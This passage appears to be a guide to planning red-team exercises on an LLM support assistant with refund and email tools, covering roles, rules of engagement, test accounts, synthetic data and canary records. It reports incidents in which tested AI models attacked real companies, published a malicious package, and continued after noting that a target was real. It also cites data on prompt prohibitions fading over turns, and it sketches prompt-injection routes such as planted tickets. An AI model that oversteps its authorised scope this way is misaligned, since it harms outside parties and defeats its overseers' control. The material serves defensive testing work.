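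The company may rent its language model from an outside supplier, send email through a mail service and make refunds through a payment firm. In UNT System's guide, suppliers can be custodians, who look after information on the owner's behalf. NIST says that an information owner who shares information with another organisation remains responsible for the rules on its use. By the same reasoning, the finance manager remains the action owner for refunds when a payment firm carries them out.

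However, she can't permit attacks on the payment firm's own computers. The testers may send requests that the assistant would normally send, but anything further needs the supplier's written agreement. NHIMG recommends involving the people who manage the keys and connections to outside services, who at this company might report to the security engineer. The supplier's tests of its model don't replace the exercise.

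A data owner may have good reason to refuse. The customer-accounts manager might accept the assistant reading real records while serving customers but object to two testers reading them as well. The lead can then offer to use invented records instead. If the manager objects to the assistant reading the records at all, even under supervision, the company should ask why it plans to let the assistant read them after launch.

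If the finance manager refuses real refunds, the testers can stop at a simulated payment, but the report then has to state that nobody tested the real payment system. If an owner refuses every version of a test, the risk goes unmeasured and a senior manager has to decide whether to launch anyway. NIST reserves this kind of decision for an authorizing official, who accepts a system's risk on the organisation's behalf. The official may delegate the daily work of managing the risk, but not the decision to accept it.

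### Who does what

The table shows the same roles from planning to repair. It adds a senior manager from outside the product team, who settles refusals and accepts any remaining risk.

| Role | Planning | Running | Stopping | Repairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test lead | Chooses scenarios and collects the owners' decisions | Directs the testers and records changes | Calls off testers and automated tools | Reports findings and repeats the attacks |
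| Application engineer | Lists prompts, data sources, tools and checks | Explains results and saves what a replay needs | Switches off individual tools | Repairs prompts, retrieval and tool code |
| Security engineer | Lists logins, network routes and logs | Matches conversations to payments and emails | Revokes the assistant's logins | Narrows permissions and fills gaps in the logs |
| Data owner | Decides which records the test may expose | Rules on data that testers discover | Withdraws permission to use the records | Decides what the assistant may read from then on |
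| Action owner | Decides what may really run, and sets the total limit | Rules on requests to go beyond the limit | Withdraws permission for the operation | Has mistaken operations reversed and sets new limits |
| Environment operator | Prepares the test environment | Watches the environment | Carries out the halt | Restores the environment |
| Senior manager | Settles refusals | Hears urgent findings | Decides whether to resume | Accepts or rejects the remaining risk |

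*Governance RACI*, an unofficial template for AI red teams, gives a more typical division of work. It has columns for the red-team lead, AI engineers, security staff, the product owner, the engineering lead and legal staff, but none for data or action owners, and no row for stopping the test. The product owner is accountable for the scope, the order of repairs and the report to senior managers, which is a problem if she has also promised a launch date.

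### The smallest workable team

NIST lets one person fill several roles as long as the roles don't create a conflict of interest. The minimum number of people a small firm needs is therefore debatable, but it is probably three for an assistant that can spend money.

In a shop with ten employees, for example, someone from outside the build team, perhaps a freelancer, could be both test lead and tester. The developer who maintains the assistant could act as application engineer, security engineer and environment operator. The founder is already responsible for the customers' data and the firm's money, so she would be both data owner and action owner, and would also supervise the exercise.

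One person can easily hold both engineering roles because both consist mostly of explaining and repairing. But the developer then checks logins he set up himself, so security engineer is the first role to give to someone else when the firm can afford it. The founder can own both the data and the actions, but she should write down her decision about records separately from her decision about refunds, because one casual "yes, go ahead" may otherwise cover both.

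The tester should not be the action owner, because he could then raise his own spending limit in the middle of a promising attack. He should not be the data owner for a similar reason. Nor should he be the environment operator, because he would have to interrupt his own work. The developer should not decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. NIST's framework similarly bars an authorizing official from owning the system under review, according to *800-137*, a set of study notes by revolveruk30.

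With only two people, one of these separations fails. If a founder built the assistant herself, hired a tester and kept every other role, she would be judging her own repairs. That may be tolerable for an assistant that only answers questions about opening hours. Even the team of three has a weakness, because the founder pays the tester and may want to launch. The outsourced testers Ren and colleagues interviewed faced this kind of pressure. A contract that entitles the tester to deliver a complete written report would help a little.

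### When legal, privacy and domain staff must join

A lawyer should take part if the exercise uses real customers' data, sends anything to people outside the company, or involves an outside tester or supplier. NHIMG says that legal staff may need to approve how a test handles data in highly regulated businesses. AISI Japan suggests that a contract with outside testers should allow audits where necessary, and could also specify who is liable if something goes wrong during the exercise.

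Legal staff may also be needed to judge the findings. *OWASP Red Teaming*, an article from the testing-software company Promptfoo, cites a case in which Air Canada was held liable for advice its chatbot gave a customer. If the support assistant promises a refund and the payment system blocks it, an engineer might record a successful defence, but a lawyer would ask whether the company now owes the customer the money.

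Privacy staff should join before any real personal record enters the test. Under NIST's framework, a senior privacy official in a US federal agency reviews a system's privacy plans before anyone authorises the system to operate. A small organisation is unlikely to have such an official, so it has good reason to use invented records.

The team needs domain experts whenever the testers can't tell a harmful answer from a harmless one. If the support assistant tells a customer he can keep using a kettle with a scorched base, somebody who knows about electrical safety has to decide how serious that is.

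## Rules that bound the exercise

By the time testing starts, the finance manager has limited the refunds and the support manager has decided which tickets the testers may see. The testers need those decisions in writing so they can check them during an attack. Security testers call the document that records such decisions the rules of engagement. It sets out what they may do, to which systems and when, and under what conditions they must stop.

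NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) includes a template for such rules. The rules permit testers to do things that company policy normally forbids, such as breaking into a system, and protect them afterwards because management has agreed to the risks in advance.

### What the rules contain

NIST's template starts with the purpose of the test. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an article from the AI Research Center, recommends naming the decision that the results will inform and the person who will make it. For the support assistant, the decision is about refunds, and the senior manager will make it.

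The next clause covers scope. NIST wants a list of the systems testers may attack, identified by network address, and an "exclude list" of those they may not. If part of the target is on another company's network, that company usually has to consent in writing. Addresses aren't enough for an LLM application, because a developer can change the system under test by rewriting its system instructions while the address stays the same. The AI Research Center's article adds the model version, the system instructions, the retrieval sources, the connected tools and the tester's level of access.

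The rules then list permitted and forbidden methods. NIST asks for prohibitions that leave no room for interpretation. "File no more than 50 tickets an hour" is clearer than "Don't overload the ticket system", which leaves a tester to guess whether 500 tickets would be too many. The template also covers files that testers create and what happens to them afterwards. The rules need to cover planted tickets in the same way, because one that stays in the archive could trigger a refund months later.

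Some useful actions are too risky to permit in advance and need approval case by case. The security company Praetorian lists several in *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing*. Its testers may guess passwords at up to one attempt per account per hour, but need the client's approval to go faster. They also need approval before they create accounts, change passwords, impersonate an existing customer or partner, remove security software, or use an attack that might crash a system. Testers explain the risk and expected outcome in each request, and someone with authority over that particular action has to approve it.

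Most of these actions are hard to undo or affect people who haven't agreed to the test. By that standard, the support assistant's testers should ask before issuing a real refund or impersonating a real customer. Praetorian gives its clients two business days to reply, which would take a fifth of a two-week exercise. An internal team can ask for an answer within an hour or two and name a deputy for each owner. If nobody answers, the tester should treat that as a refusal.

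The rules for testing the support assistant should list what is in scope and exclude everything else. Praetorian does the reverse, treating everything the client owns as in scope unless the client excludes it. That makes sense when testers are looking for machines the client has forgotten about, but the support assistant can send email, and nobody could list all the people it must not write to.

NIST suggests testing live systems in the evening, when fewer people are using them. Office hours are better for a test copy of the assistant because its owners are there to answer questions. The contact list should include the testers, the managers and the staff who respond to security incidents.

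The evidence clause covers how testers collect, store, send and destroy their data. NIST treats all test results as sensitive because they describe weaknesses an attacker could use. It also recommends recording the time, tool and commands of every test, partly so testers can defend themselves if someone blames them for an unrelated fault.

The stop conditions cover harm caused by the test and the discovery of a real attacker. NIST also asks for the rules to explain how testing can resume. The test team's leader and senior management sign the rules, and any later departure from them normally needs written permission from one of the original signatories or the person in command.

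The AI Research Center's article recommends fixing the target, the testers' authority and the standard of evidence, and leaving testers free to explore within those limits. Real attackers have no rules, and the article acknowledges that an exercise becomes predictable when its rules dictate every prompt. The recommendation seems right, although some realistic attacks will still be off limits, and the test lead should list them in the report as untested.

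### A written rule and an enforced boundary

Testers can misread, forget or ignore a written rule such as "Do not email real customers." An enforced boundary is a technical limit that holds whatever the tester does, such as a mail server that delivers only to test inboxes.

Any rule whose breach would harm outsiders needs a technical limit to back it up. Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, put the principle this way in SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*: "don't rely on intent, rely on controls." A stranger who receives an alarming email about his account didn't agree to the exercise and may not know whom to call. A written rule may be enough when a breach would affect only the company, which chose to run the exercise and can clean up after it. If a tester files 60 tickets instead of 50, for example,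 somebody has to delete ten more.

Technical limits vary in strength. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder describes a scale from zero to four for restrictions on an AI agent. At level one, the agent can ignore the restriction. At level two, the agent can't get around it from inside, but the person running the system could change the settings. At level three, the operating system enforces the restriction, and nobody can reverse it once it is set. A mail server with a list of permitted inboxes is probably at level two, so its reliability depends on the person who configures it.

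Draft rules for the support assistant might therefore put each written rule beside its technical limit.

| Clause | Written rule | Technical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether an attacker can use the assistant to obtain refunds, change addresses or read other customers' data. The senior manager will use the results to choose a refund limit. | None |
| In scope | Attack only version 14 of the test assistant, its copy of the ticket archive, the simulated payment service and the test mail server. | The test network connects to nothing outside except the rented language model |
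| Out of scope | Leave everything else alone, including the live assistant, staff accounts and suppliers' computers. | Test logins don't work on live systems |
| Permitted methods | Type anything into the chat. File up to 50 tickets an hour from the test accounts. | The ticket system rejects the 51st |
| Forbidden methods | Do not send anything to anyone outside the test team. | The mail server delivers only to test inboxes |
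| Ask first | Ask the finance manager before any real refund, and the data owner before opening records that these rules don't list. No answer means no. | The payment service can't move real money until the environment operator connects it, with the finance manager's consent |
| Hours | Test from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays, 9 to 20 November. Automated testers may run overnight, with simulated payments only. | Test logins expire at 17:00 on 20 November |
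| Contacts | Call the test lead with questions and the environment operator in an emergency. Each has a deputy. | None |
| Evidence | Record the time, account, text and result of every attempt. Keep the records in the exercise folder. | Only the team can open the folder |
| Stop | Stop and call the environment operator if a message reaches an outsider, real money moves, a real customer's data appears unexpectedly, or something works that the technical limits should have blocked. | The operator can disconnect the assistant |
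| Signatures | The test lead, the testers, the data and action owners and the senior manager sign. | The security engineer opens the test logins after the last signature |

### The Irregular cases

A series of accidents in 2026 shows what can happen when the written description of a test environment is wrong. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers before release, runs some of its tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated company's computers and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told its Claude models in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet.

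Anthropic attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, later said the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular fixed this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

The mistake came to light in July, when Anthropic checked its own records in response to a separate incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in six of them. In four runs, a model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry,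 and 15 outside systems installed it. In the remaining run, a model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped when it recognised that the company was real. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed.

In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. The first review had missed a group of records that also involved internet access. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

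The problem occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen records would have had a 96% chance of missing it. Reading a sample of records afterwards therefore can't replace checking the network beforehand.

OpenAI (2026) describes a similar case in Irregular's tests. It had also told its models they had no internet access. One of them found a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name, exploited a basic weakness and used login details to operate the site. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular says its customers' disclosures all stem from the same underlying issue, so the OpenAI case shouldn't count as independent evidence. Irregular normally checks that an invented company name doesn't belong to anyone, but its check missed this little-known domain.

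All these accounts come from the companies involved. One critic told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that outsiders could not check anything in Irregular's post. Anthropic has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

### Why the prompt didn't keep the models offline

The statement "You have no internet access" describes the environment without forbidding internet use, so a model could follow every instruction in the prompt and still use a working connection. According to Anthropic, none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope or restricted where the model could look. Irregular says that in the exercise with the matching name, the instructions gave the target's name and internal addresses. Both accounts can be true, because naming a target doesn't rule out attacking other systems. Only the network block would have kept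 the models offline, and it was not in place.

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were mainly an operational failure, because the models had treated real systems as part of the simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had also interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on. The model that attacked the company with the matching name had written in its reasoning that the target was real, but it treated being able to reach the target from the exercise network as permission to attack. Correct information about the environment would therefore not have been enough to stop it.

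To test whether clearer rules would have helped, Anthropic replayed parts of the incidents with edited text. In replays of the malicious-package run, it inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model never stopped without the reminder. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had received, 55% when it had taken one turn since the reminder, and 40% after three turns.

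In the run with the matching company name, the model kept interacting with the real site in about 69% of unedited replays. Evidence that the business was real made almost no difference. A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23%, and a firm note from the user prohibiting access cut it to zero.

Clear prohibitions can therefore work on a model, but their effect may fade as it works. The percentages are only a rough guide, because the replays began partway through runs that were already going wrong and another model judged the results. Even so, a rule at the top of a long prompt is probably weak protection against an automated tester that will run all night.

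In the support-assistant exercise, the closest match to these models is an automated tester, which also has a goal and a reason to keep trying. False statements are dangerous with human testers too. If the lead wrongly tells a tester that the mail server is a dummy, the tester may make the assistant email any address he can think of.

### Checks before the start

The environment operator should test the network limit instead of relying on a diagram or a supplier's assurance. She can try to open an outside website and email an outside mailbox that the company controls. Both attempts should fail. She needs to repeat them from every machine in the test and through the assistant's own tools, because in one of the Irregular runs the model reached the internet through the machines it was attacking.

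In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It now wants testers to verify the test environment's isolation before every evaluation, and to let the model try to escape first, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. A company with a simple support assistant may not need the escape attempt, but it should verify the isolation again whenever someone changes the environment.

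The test lead should check every invented company, domain, email address and phone number against real ones. Irregular recommends repeating this check before each run because people constantly register new domains. Domains ending in .test are safer because internet standards reserve them for testing and nobody can register them. For the support assistant, the greatest risk probably comes from the invented customer records. If a developer makes up an email address for "Jane Smith" at a popular mail provider, a real Jane Smith may well own it.

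The lead also needs to check that an automated tester's task is possible. Anthropic warns that agents often look for other routes when a target is offline. In one Irregular run, the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours and the model looked for it on the internet. When Anthropic replayed that moment with an instruction allowing the model to give up without penalty, the model gave up within four turns every time. The command for giving up also has to work. In the January incident, the model tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it.

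The prompt for an automated tester should state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundary. Anthropic recommends phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". Such an instruction still applies if someone has left the connection open.

Finally, the security engineer should record the configuration that the team actually used. If she discovers months later that the mail server's list of permitted inboxes was switched off for two days, she will need to know which attacks ran on those days and whether any messages got out. A commentary in SC Media recommends a dated record of every run, with the version of the test environment, the network policy in force, the list of targets, the model and its safeguards, and a reference to the stored evidence. It was written for customers of outside testing firms, but most of the list suits an internal exercise.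 The record should also include the results of the network check, because an entry that just said "isolated" would have been wrong in Irregular's case.

### The dispute over live internet access

The Irregular models were online by mistake, but some specialists think certain tests should use the internet deliberately. In Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), Lahav argues that a test of a model's abilities must be as close as possible to the threat it is meant to measure. His company says in its post that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for this, because real attackers rely on the internet.

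The argument's premise is that a model cut off from the internet may perform worse than it would for a criminal, so a developer could underestimate the danger and release the model with too few safeguards. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) had raised the same concern, noting that an offline test may no longer represent a realistic risk and that missing a dangerous ability can lead to bad decisions. Irregular has a commercial interest in realistic testing, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Measuring how much the same model's results differ online and offline would make it more persuasive.

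On the other side, an open letter with 499 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asks organisations to start by disconnecting models that can carry out cyberattacks. According to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), the signatories argue that nobody can predict these models' behaviour well enough, and that future accidents could damage critical infrastructure. Much of that damage would fall on outsiders who never agreed to the test, and the Irregular cases suggest that they might not notice an attack. Established security practice also supports this side, since NIST expects written consent from the owner of any outside network that a test includes.

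Lahav wants controlled access for certain models, and the letter treats disconnection as a default, with careful limits on any model that stays online. They differ mainly on how much proof of safety a tester should provide before connecting a model. It seems fair to expect that proof from the developer, who benefits from a realistic test while strangers share the risk.

A middle arrangement would begin with a short list of permitted sites. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for testing highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend a strict list of this kind, a monitored gateway for all permitted traffic, and tests of the controls before anyone relies on them. Before allowing internet access, Anthropic will work with its outside testers to establish whether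 they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope.

A list of permitted sites isn't enough. A public software registry would be an obvious site to permit, because attackers download tools there, but one of the Claude models did its damage by uploading to one. The gateway would have to allow downloads and block uploads. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* also distinguishes permission to use a tool from permission for every use of it. The rules also need to state which uses are allowed. The UK AI Security Institute had not done this when it deliberately gave agents internet access in July, and some of them acted outside the exercise.

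These precautions would make the test less realistic, since a criminal's model has no gateway. The loss of realism may be acceptable if the model can still find the information and tools it needs.

This dispute has little bearing on tests of the support assistant. The testers' imagined attacker works through the chat window and the ticket form, and the company can reproduce both on a closed network. The testers need an outside connection only to the rented language model. If the company later lets the assistant read web pages, the testers can host malicious pages on a server inside the test network.

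## Test accounts and test data

Every attack on the support assistant starts from a login, and the login determines whether the result is a flaw. A customer who gets the assistant to read out another customer's address has exposed a serious problem, but a support supervisor who does the same is probably using the assistant as intended.

### What makes an account realistic

A realistic test account has the permissions, history and connected data of a real type of user. A customer account at the retailer has an address, a few orders, one or two old tickets and no access to anyone else's data. A support agent account has a queue of open tickets, some past conversations and the same access as the company's real agents.

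This matters more for LLM applications than for an ordinary website, because many of them retrieve data and act with the user's permissions. For example, Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software, draws on the user's documents, emails, chats and meetings, and only surfaces company data that the user has permission to view. The model can therefore receive different text when two employees type the same question.

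An empty test account can hide real flaws. If the test customer has no orders, no attack can obtain a refund, and a tester may record the failure as a successful defence.

New accounts also tend to have less leftover access than real ones. An agent with six years at the company may still be able to open files from a project she left long ago. Microsoft tells administrators to look for overshared content and clean up unused sites as they prepare for Copilot, presumably because leftover access is common. The test account should have the access that a typical agent has, even where that is more than the company intended. The team can report any excess access as a finding before the attacks begin.

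An administrator account causes the opposite problem. Its holder can open every record, so she may report that the assistant leaked data which no real attacker could have reached from the chat window. She would also be unlikely to notice that the support assistant ignores user permissions, because it could never show her anything she wasn't already entitled to see. The assistant connects to the payment system through one service account for every customer. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* lists a similar arrangement as a weakness, in which a tool that should work for one user connects with a privileged account that covers all of them. Google's *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* advises Android developers to let a model act only with the permissions of the user it is acting for.

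"Excessive agency" is OWASP's term for an application that has more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. It ranked sixth in OWASP's 2025 list of the main risks to LLM applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it rose to third in the 2026 edition. OWASP (2026) says it drew on thousands of real incidents as well as experts' opinions for that edition.

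### Two attempts from three kinds of account

Suppose support agents and their supervisors also use the assistant, through a staff screen. The testers get a customer account, an agent account and a supervisor account, and make the same two requests from each. The first is for the record of another customer, Customer B. The second is for a $120 refund on an order past the 30-day return period. Only supervisors may grant such refunds.

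| Account | Read Customer B's record | Refund $120 on a late order |
|---|---|---|
| Customer A | Refuse | Refuse, even on A's own order |
| Support agent | Allow while the agent is handling B's ticket, otherwise refuse | Refuse, and offer to pass the request to a supervisor |
| Supervisor | Allow | Allow, and record who approved it |

The lead should fill in this table with the data and action owners before the attacks start.

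The two columns cover different flaws. Broken object-level authorisation means the software doesn't properly check whether a user may access a particular item, such as Customer B's record. Broken function-level authorisation means it doesn't properly check whether the user may perform a particular operation, such as a late refund. If an agent gets the late refund on a ticket she is handling, the flaw is function-level, because she may access that customer's record but may not issue late refunds. The planted kettle ticket in the earlier example exposed an object-level flaw, because customers may ask for refunds but the order belonged to someone else.

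Both flaws are much older than language models. They appear in OWASP's 2023 list of risks to APIs, the interfaces through which programs send each other requests. ISACA's *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10* gives object-level failures as the first entry, and Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, gives function-level failures as the fifth. CISA's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), written with the US National Security Agency and Australia's cyber security centre, uses slightly different terms. It calls a flaw "horizontal" if it lets a user see the data of someone at the same level, and "object-level" only if it lets a user change or delete an item.

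On an ordinary website, an attacker can sometimes see another customer's data by changing a customer number in the web address. CISA cites a US financial company that exposed more than 800 million files in 2019, including bank statements and mortgage documents, and warns that attackers can find and exploit such flaws at scale with automated tools. No standard software fixes these flaws, because each application has its own rules about who may see what. In an LLM application, the attacker may not need the number, because they can ask the assistant to look up "the last person who complained about a kettle".

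One account per class is the right starting point, but the support-assistant exercise also needs a second customer account to serve as Customer B. OWASP's *Testing for Insecure Direct Object References (OTG-AUTHZ-004)* recommends at least two users who own different things, along with users at different levels of privilege. With the second account, the testers know exactly which record to target, don't have to guess order numbers, and don't expose a real customer if the attack works.

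The report has to name the account used for every result. SANS expects a finding to state what the attacker controls and which boundary they crossed. "The assistant disclosed a customer's address" omits both. An engineer would know what to repair from "A customer with one ordinary account obtained another customer's address."

### When the model refuses but the system would have agreed

Some applications tell the model who the user is and rely on it to respect that user's permissions. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) describes a small chatbot that the security firm deliberately built with this weakness. Its three tools check the weather, fetch a company document and send an email. An administrator may use all three, while an ordinary test user may use only the weather tool. The software puts the user's role and permissions in front of each message, but no code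 checks them before a tool runs.

NVISO attacked the chatbot with an automated tool that writes prompts, sends them and has another model grade the replies. The grader marked the chatbot's behavior as correct in 93.33% of cases. A manual check found a successful attack that the grader had missed, which lowered the figure to 86.66%. When the tool refined its attacks over repeated attempts, the figure fell to 73.3%. These percentages fit a set of only 15 cases, with two successful attacks in the first run and four in the second, so the second run's higher success rate could be partly luck. The chatbot was certainly vulnerable, because its code would have allowed every one of those requests.

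SC Media concludes that a model's refusal doesn't prove the system would have blocked the request. It recommends simulating a model that cooperates with the attacker and checking whether the software still stops the action. For the support assistant, the application engineer can log in as Customer A and send the refund tool the same call a tricked model would send. If the payment goes through, the system has a flaw, even if testers tried for two weeks and couldn't get the model to make that call.

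Retrieval needs the same treatment. SC Media's *What AI validation actually tests* says the software should block a forbidden record before it reaches the model. The engineer therefore has to read the text the software assembled for the model as well as the reply. If Customer B's record is in the assembled text, the retrieval check has failed, and B is protected only if the model leaves the record out of its reply.

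According to the article, access rules must also be working before testers test retrieval. The testers should first log in to the ordinary website as Customer A and try to open Customer B's record. If they can open it, the fault lies outside the assistant, and a failed retrieval test would lead the engineer to the wrong code.

All of this requires real logins. Typing "I am a supervisor" into the chat is a fair attack to try, but it doesn't show what the assistant would do for an actual supervisor. Some automated tools have a similar limit. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* points out that any roles or permissions in tests with PyRIT, a red-teaming toolkit, are simulated and don't correspond to controls that the system enforces. The lead can still use such a tool if it sends its prompts through a real test account.

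### Limits on each account

The security engineer creates the accounts from the permission table, giving each one only the permissions its class of user has. If a tester needs to see the logs, she gives him a separate login for that. Otherwise, permissions added for convenience would gradually turn the "customer" account into an administrator account.

Each login needs one named holder. If both testers use the supervisor account, nobody can tell afterwards which of them approved a refund. An automated tester gets its own login, in the name of the person responsible for it.

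The credentials should expire quickly. The draft rules let the testers' logins work until the last day, which is reasonable for two people who use them every day. An overnight tool's login could expire at 9:00 the next morning, so that somebody has to decide each day whether to run it again. The environment operator also needs to be able to revoke any login at once.

Each account also needs caps on what it can spend and send. OWASP suggests limiting how fast an assistant can send email, but says this only reduces the damage while people work out what is happening. Spending needs separate caps for refunds and for use of the rented language model, because an automated tester can run up a large model bill without issuing any refunds. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a security vendor's summary of the new list, recommends hard spending caps and automatic cut-offs for agents stuck in loops.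 The finance manager's limit on total refunds has to cover all the accounts together.

A cap on refunds can distort the results. Suppose the exercise allows each account five refunds a day, and the cap blocks a tester's sixth attempt. Customers won't have that cap after launch, so the blocked attempt doesn't test the assistant's defences. The payment log should record whether the exercise's cap or the product's own limit blocked a refund, and the lead should count only the product's limit as a defence. With simulated payments, the finance manager can set the cap much higher and learn how many refunds one thief could collect.

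The software should tag all activity from the test accounts so that the team can later separate it from other activity. The tag should go in a log field that the model never receives. If a test customer's surname is "Redteam-Test", the model may respond differently than it would to a real customer, and the testers will be measuring that altered response.

When the exercise ends, the security engineer removes the accounts, and the application engineer removes any data the accounts left behind. Deleting a planted ticket from the archive may not be enough, because many applications keep a second copy of each document in a search index. The application engineer should search for the ticket through the assistant and confirm that it no longer appears.

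### Real, masked and synthetic data

The accounts need records to read. The company can copy real records, mask a copy by replacing the details that identify people, or invent records (synthetic data).

Real records make the most realistic test data and do the most harm if they leak. In IT Brew's *When a test platform fails* (2025), the security specialist Rob Forbes recalls a major retailer that accidentally used live customer data in a test system for customer logins. The system was also connected to the live databases, for which developers had administrator accounts, and changes made during testing spread to real accounts. Forbes's team had to pull the system back before anyone found it on the internet. This is one man's recollection of an unnamed company from a few years ago, but something similar could happen at the company with the support assistant. If its test copy is badly separated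 from the live system, a tester who changes an address could send a real customer's parcel to the wrong house.

Evidence of how often companies use real data outside their live systems is weak. IT Brew cites a survey of 250 organisations by Perforce, which sells software-development tools, in which 86% allowed "data compliance exceptions" outside their live systems. Perforce may benefit from making the problem look large. The figure also counts only whether organisations permit exceptions, so it doesn't show how much real data they use or how much of it leaks.

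Forbes's team afterwards took a snapshot of the customer data and ran it through a tool that removed sensitive details such as account numbers and addresses. Masking keeps much of the useful irregularity of real records, such as customers with nine open tickets or orders with missing dates. It works best on fields with a fixed purpose. The ticket archive is harder to mask because a customer may mention her illness or her daughter's school in a complaint about a kettle, and a tool that looks for account numbers will leave that in. The masking also has to be consistent. If "Jane Smith" becomes "Ann Brown" in the orders and "Lucy Green" in the tickets, the assistant can't connect the two and the test account loses its history.

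Synthetic records are a good default because they avoid most of the privacy risk, as long as the names and addresses don't belong to real people. For example, when Dell confirmed a breach of a product demonstration test environment in July 2025, it said the data there was mainly synthetic, public or otherwise not sensitive, though this is the company's own account.

People who invent test records make them too neat. A developer who writes 200 tickets will probably give each one a clear subject, correct spelling and a single order number. Real customers send three complaints in one message and quote somebody else's order by mistake. For the support assistant, the team could start with synthetic customers and orders, then have an experienced support agent write tickets like the ones she sees every day. This would take her a few days. If the tickets still seem unrealistic, the team could use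 a masked copy of the archive, but someone has to read a sample first to look for details that the masking missed.

John Pettit, a technology executive who also spoke to IT Brew, applies the same access restrictions and security monitoring to any test system containing company data as he does to a live system. By that standard, a masked archive also needs proper protection, since the masking may have missed something.

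### Canary records

A canary record is an invented entry that the team plants in a data store so that its appearance elsewhere proves a leak. For example, the team might give Customer B the address "41 Tarnquill Street", which appears nowhere else in the company's data. If the assistant shows that address to Customer A, it has leaked B's record. Software can search every reply, outgoing email and tool call for the address, which is quicker and more reliable than asking another model whether a reply looks like a leak.

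Canaries also help distinguish leaked text from text the model invented. In one successful attack on NVISO's chatbot, the test user asked for a file of airline contract rates. The chatbot replied with what it called the file's contents, but the text was a generic list of travel-booking procedures. The grader counted this as a failure because the chatbot claimed to have fetched the file. From the reply alone, a reader couldn't tell whether the document tool had supplied the text (NVISO's tools return made-up data) or the model had written it. A distinctive phrase in the file would have made the source clear.

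Each data store, and each important record within it, should have its own canary phrase so that a leaked phrase identifies its source. The testers shouldn't know the phrases in advance. If a tester types "Does anyone live on Tarnquill Street?" and the assistant repeats the name, the match isn't evidence of a leak.

A canary phrase that never appears in the model's replies is much weaker evidence than one that does, because the model may have summarised the record, translated it or given only the town. The team should also search the text that the software sent to the model, where the phrase would normally appear word for word. If the phrase was sent during Customer A's conversation, the retrieval check has failed, even if A never saw it.

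### When realism and safety conflict

It is better to copy a real support agent's permissions to a test account, and fill it with invented tickets modelled on hers, than to borrow her account. Borrowing would save setup work and give the tester an account with years of history, but he could then read her messages and her customers' records, and every refund he obtained would appear in the logs under her name. If money went missing that week, she would have trouble proving that she didn't take it. Her consent doesn't solve this, because she can't consent on behalf of the customers and colleagues who wrote to her. A copied account also works when the scenario is a stolen staff password, since the testers can start with the password to that account.

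A flaw that appears only with production data is harder to reproduce. Suppose the assistant sometimes confuses two customers with the same name. The 200 customers in the test copy all have different names, so the flaw never appears there. The engineer can ask the database administrator for facts about the live data that don't identify anyone, such as how many customers share a name or how long the longest ticket is, and build those features into the synthetic records. Most such flaws should become reproducible once somebody knows which feature of the data matters.

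If the flaw still doesn't appear, the company may need a narrow test on the live data. The team could add two invented customers with the same name to the live system as canary records, switch off refunds, emails and address changes, and ask the assistant about one of them. The assistant might still return a real person's record by mistake, so the data owner has to accept that risk, and one authorised employee should see the replies before anyone else does. Ten questions like this would be much easier to justify than giving two testers and an automated tool a full copy of the database for a fortnight.

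Testers sometimes come across real personal data by accident. For example, a masked ticket may still contain a customer's phone number and an account of her divorce. Under the draft rules, the tester stops and calls the environment operator. The tester should write down the time, the account in use, the ticket number and the kind of data, but not copy the text or take a screenshot. The data owner and the privacy staff then decide what happens to the record. They also need to know where else the data has gone, because the automated tester's log and the language model supplier's records may contain it too.

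One example is enough to prove that the problem exists. The tester may want to collect more to show how serious it is, but the engineer can usually use the code and the database to work out how many records were exposed, without anyone reading another customer's ticket.

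## What defenders can see

Customer B's canary address proves a leak only if the system records the conversation and somebody searches the record. Security staff call such records telemetry, which includes everything a system stores about its own operation, from a customer's message to the network traffic that follows it.

### Six kinds of telemetry

Each kind would reveal some attacks on the support assistant and miss others.

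| Telemetry | What it contains | An attack it would reveal | An attack it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
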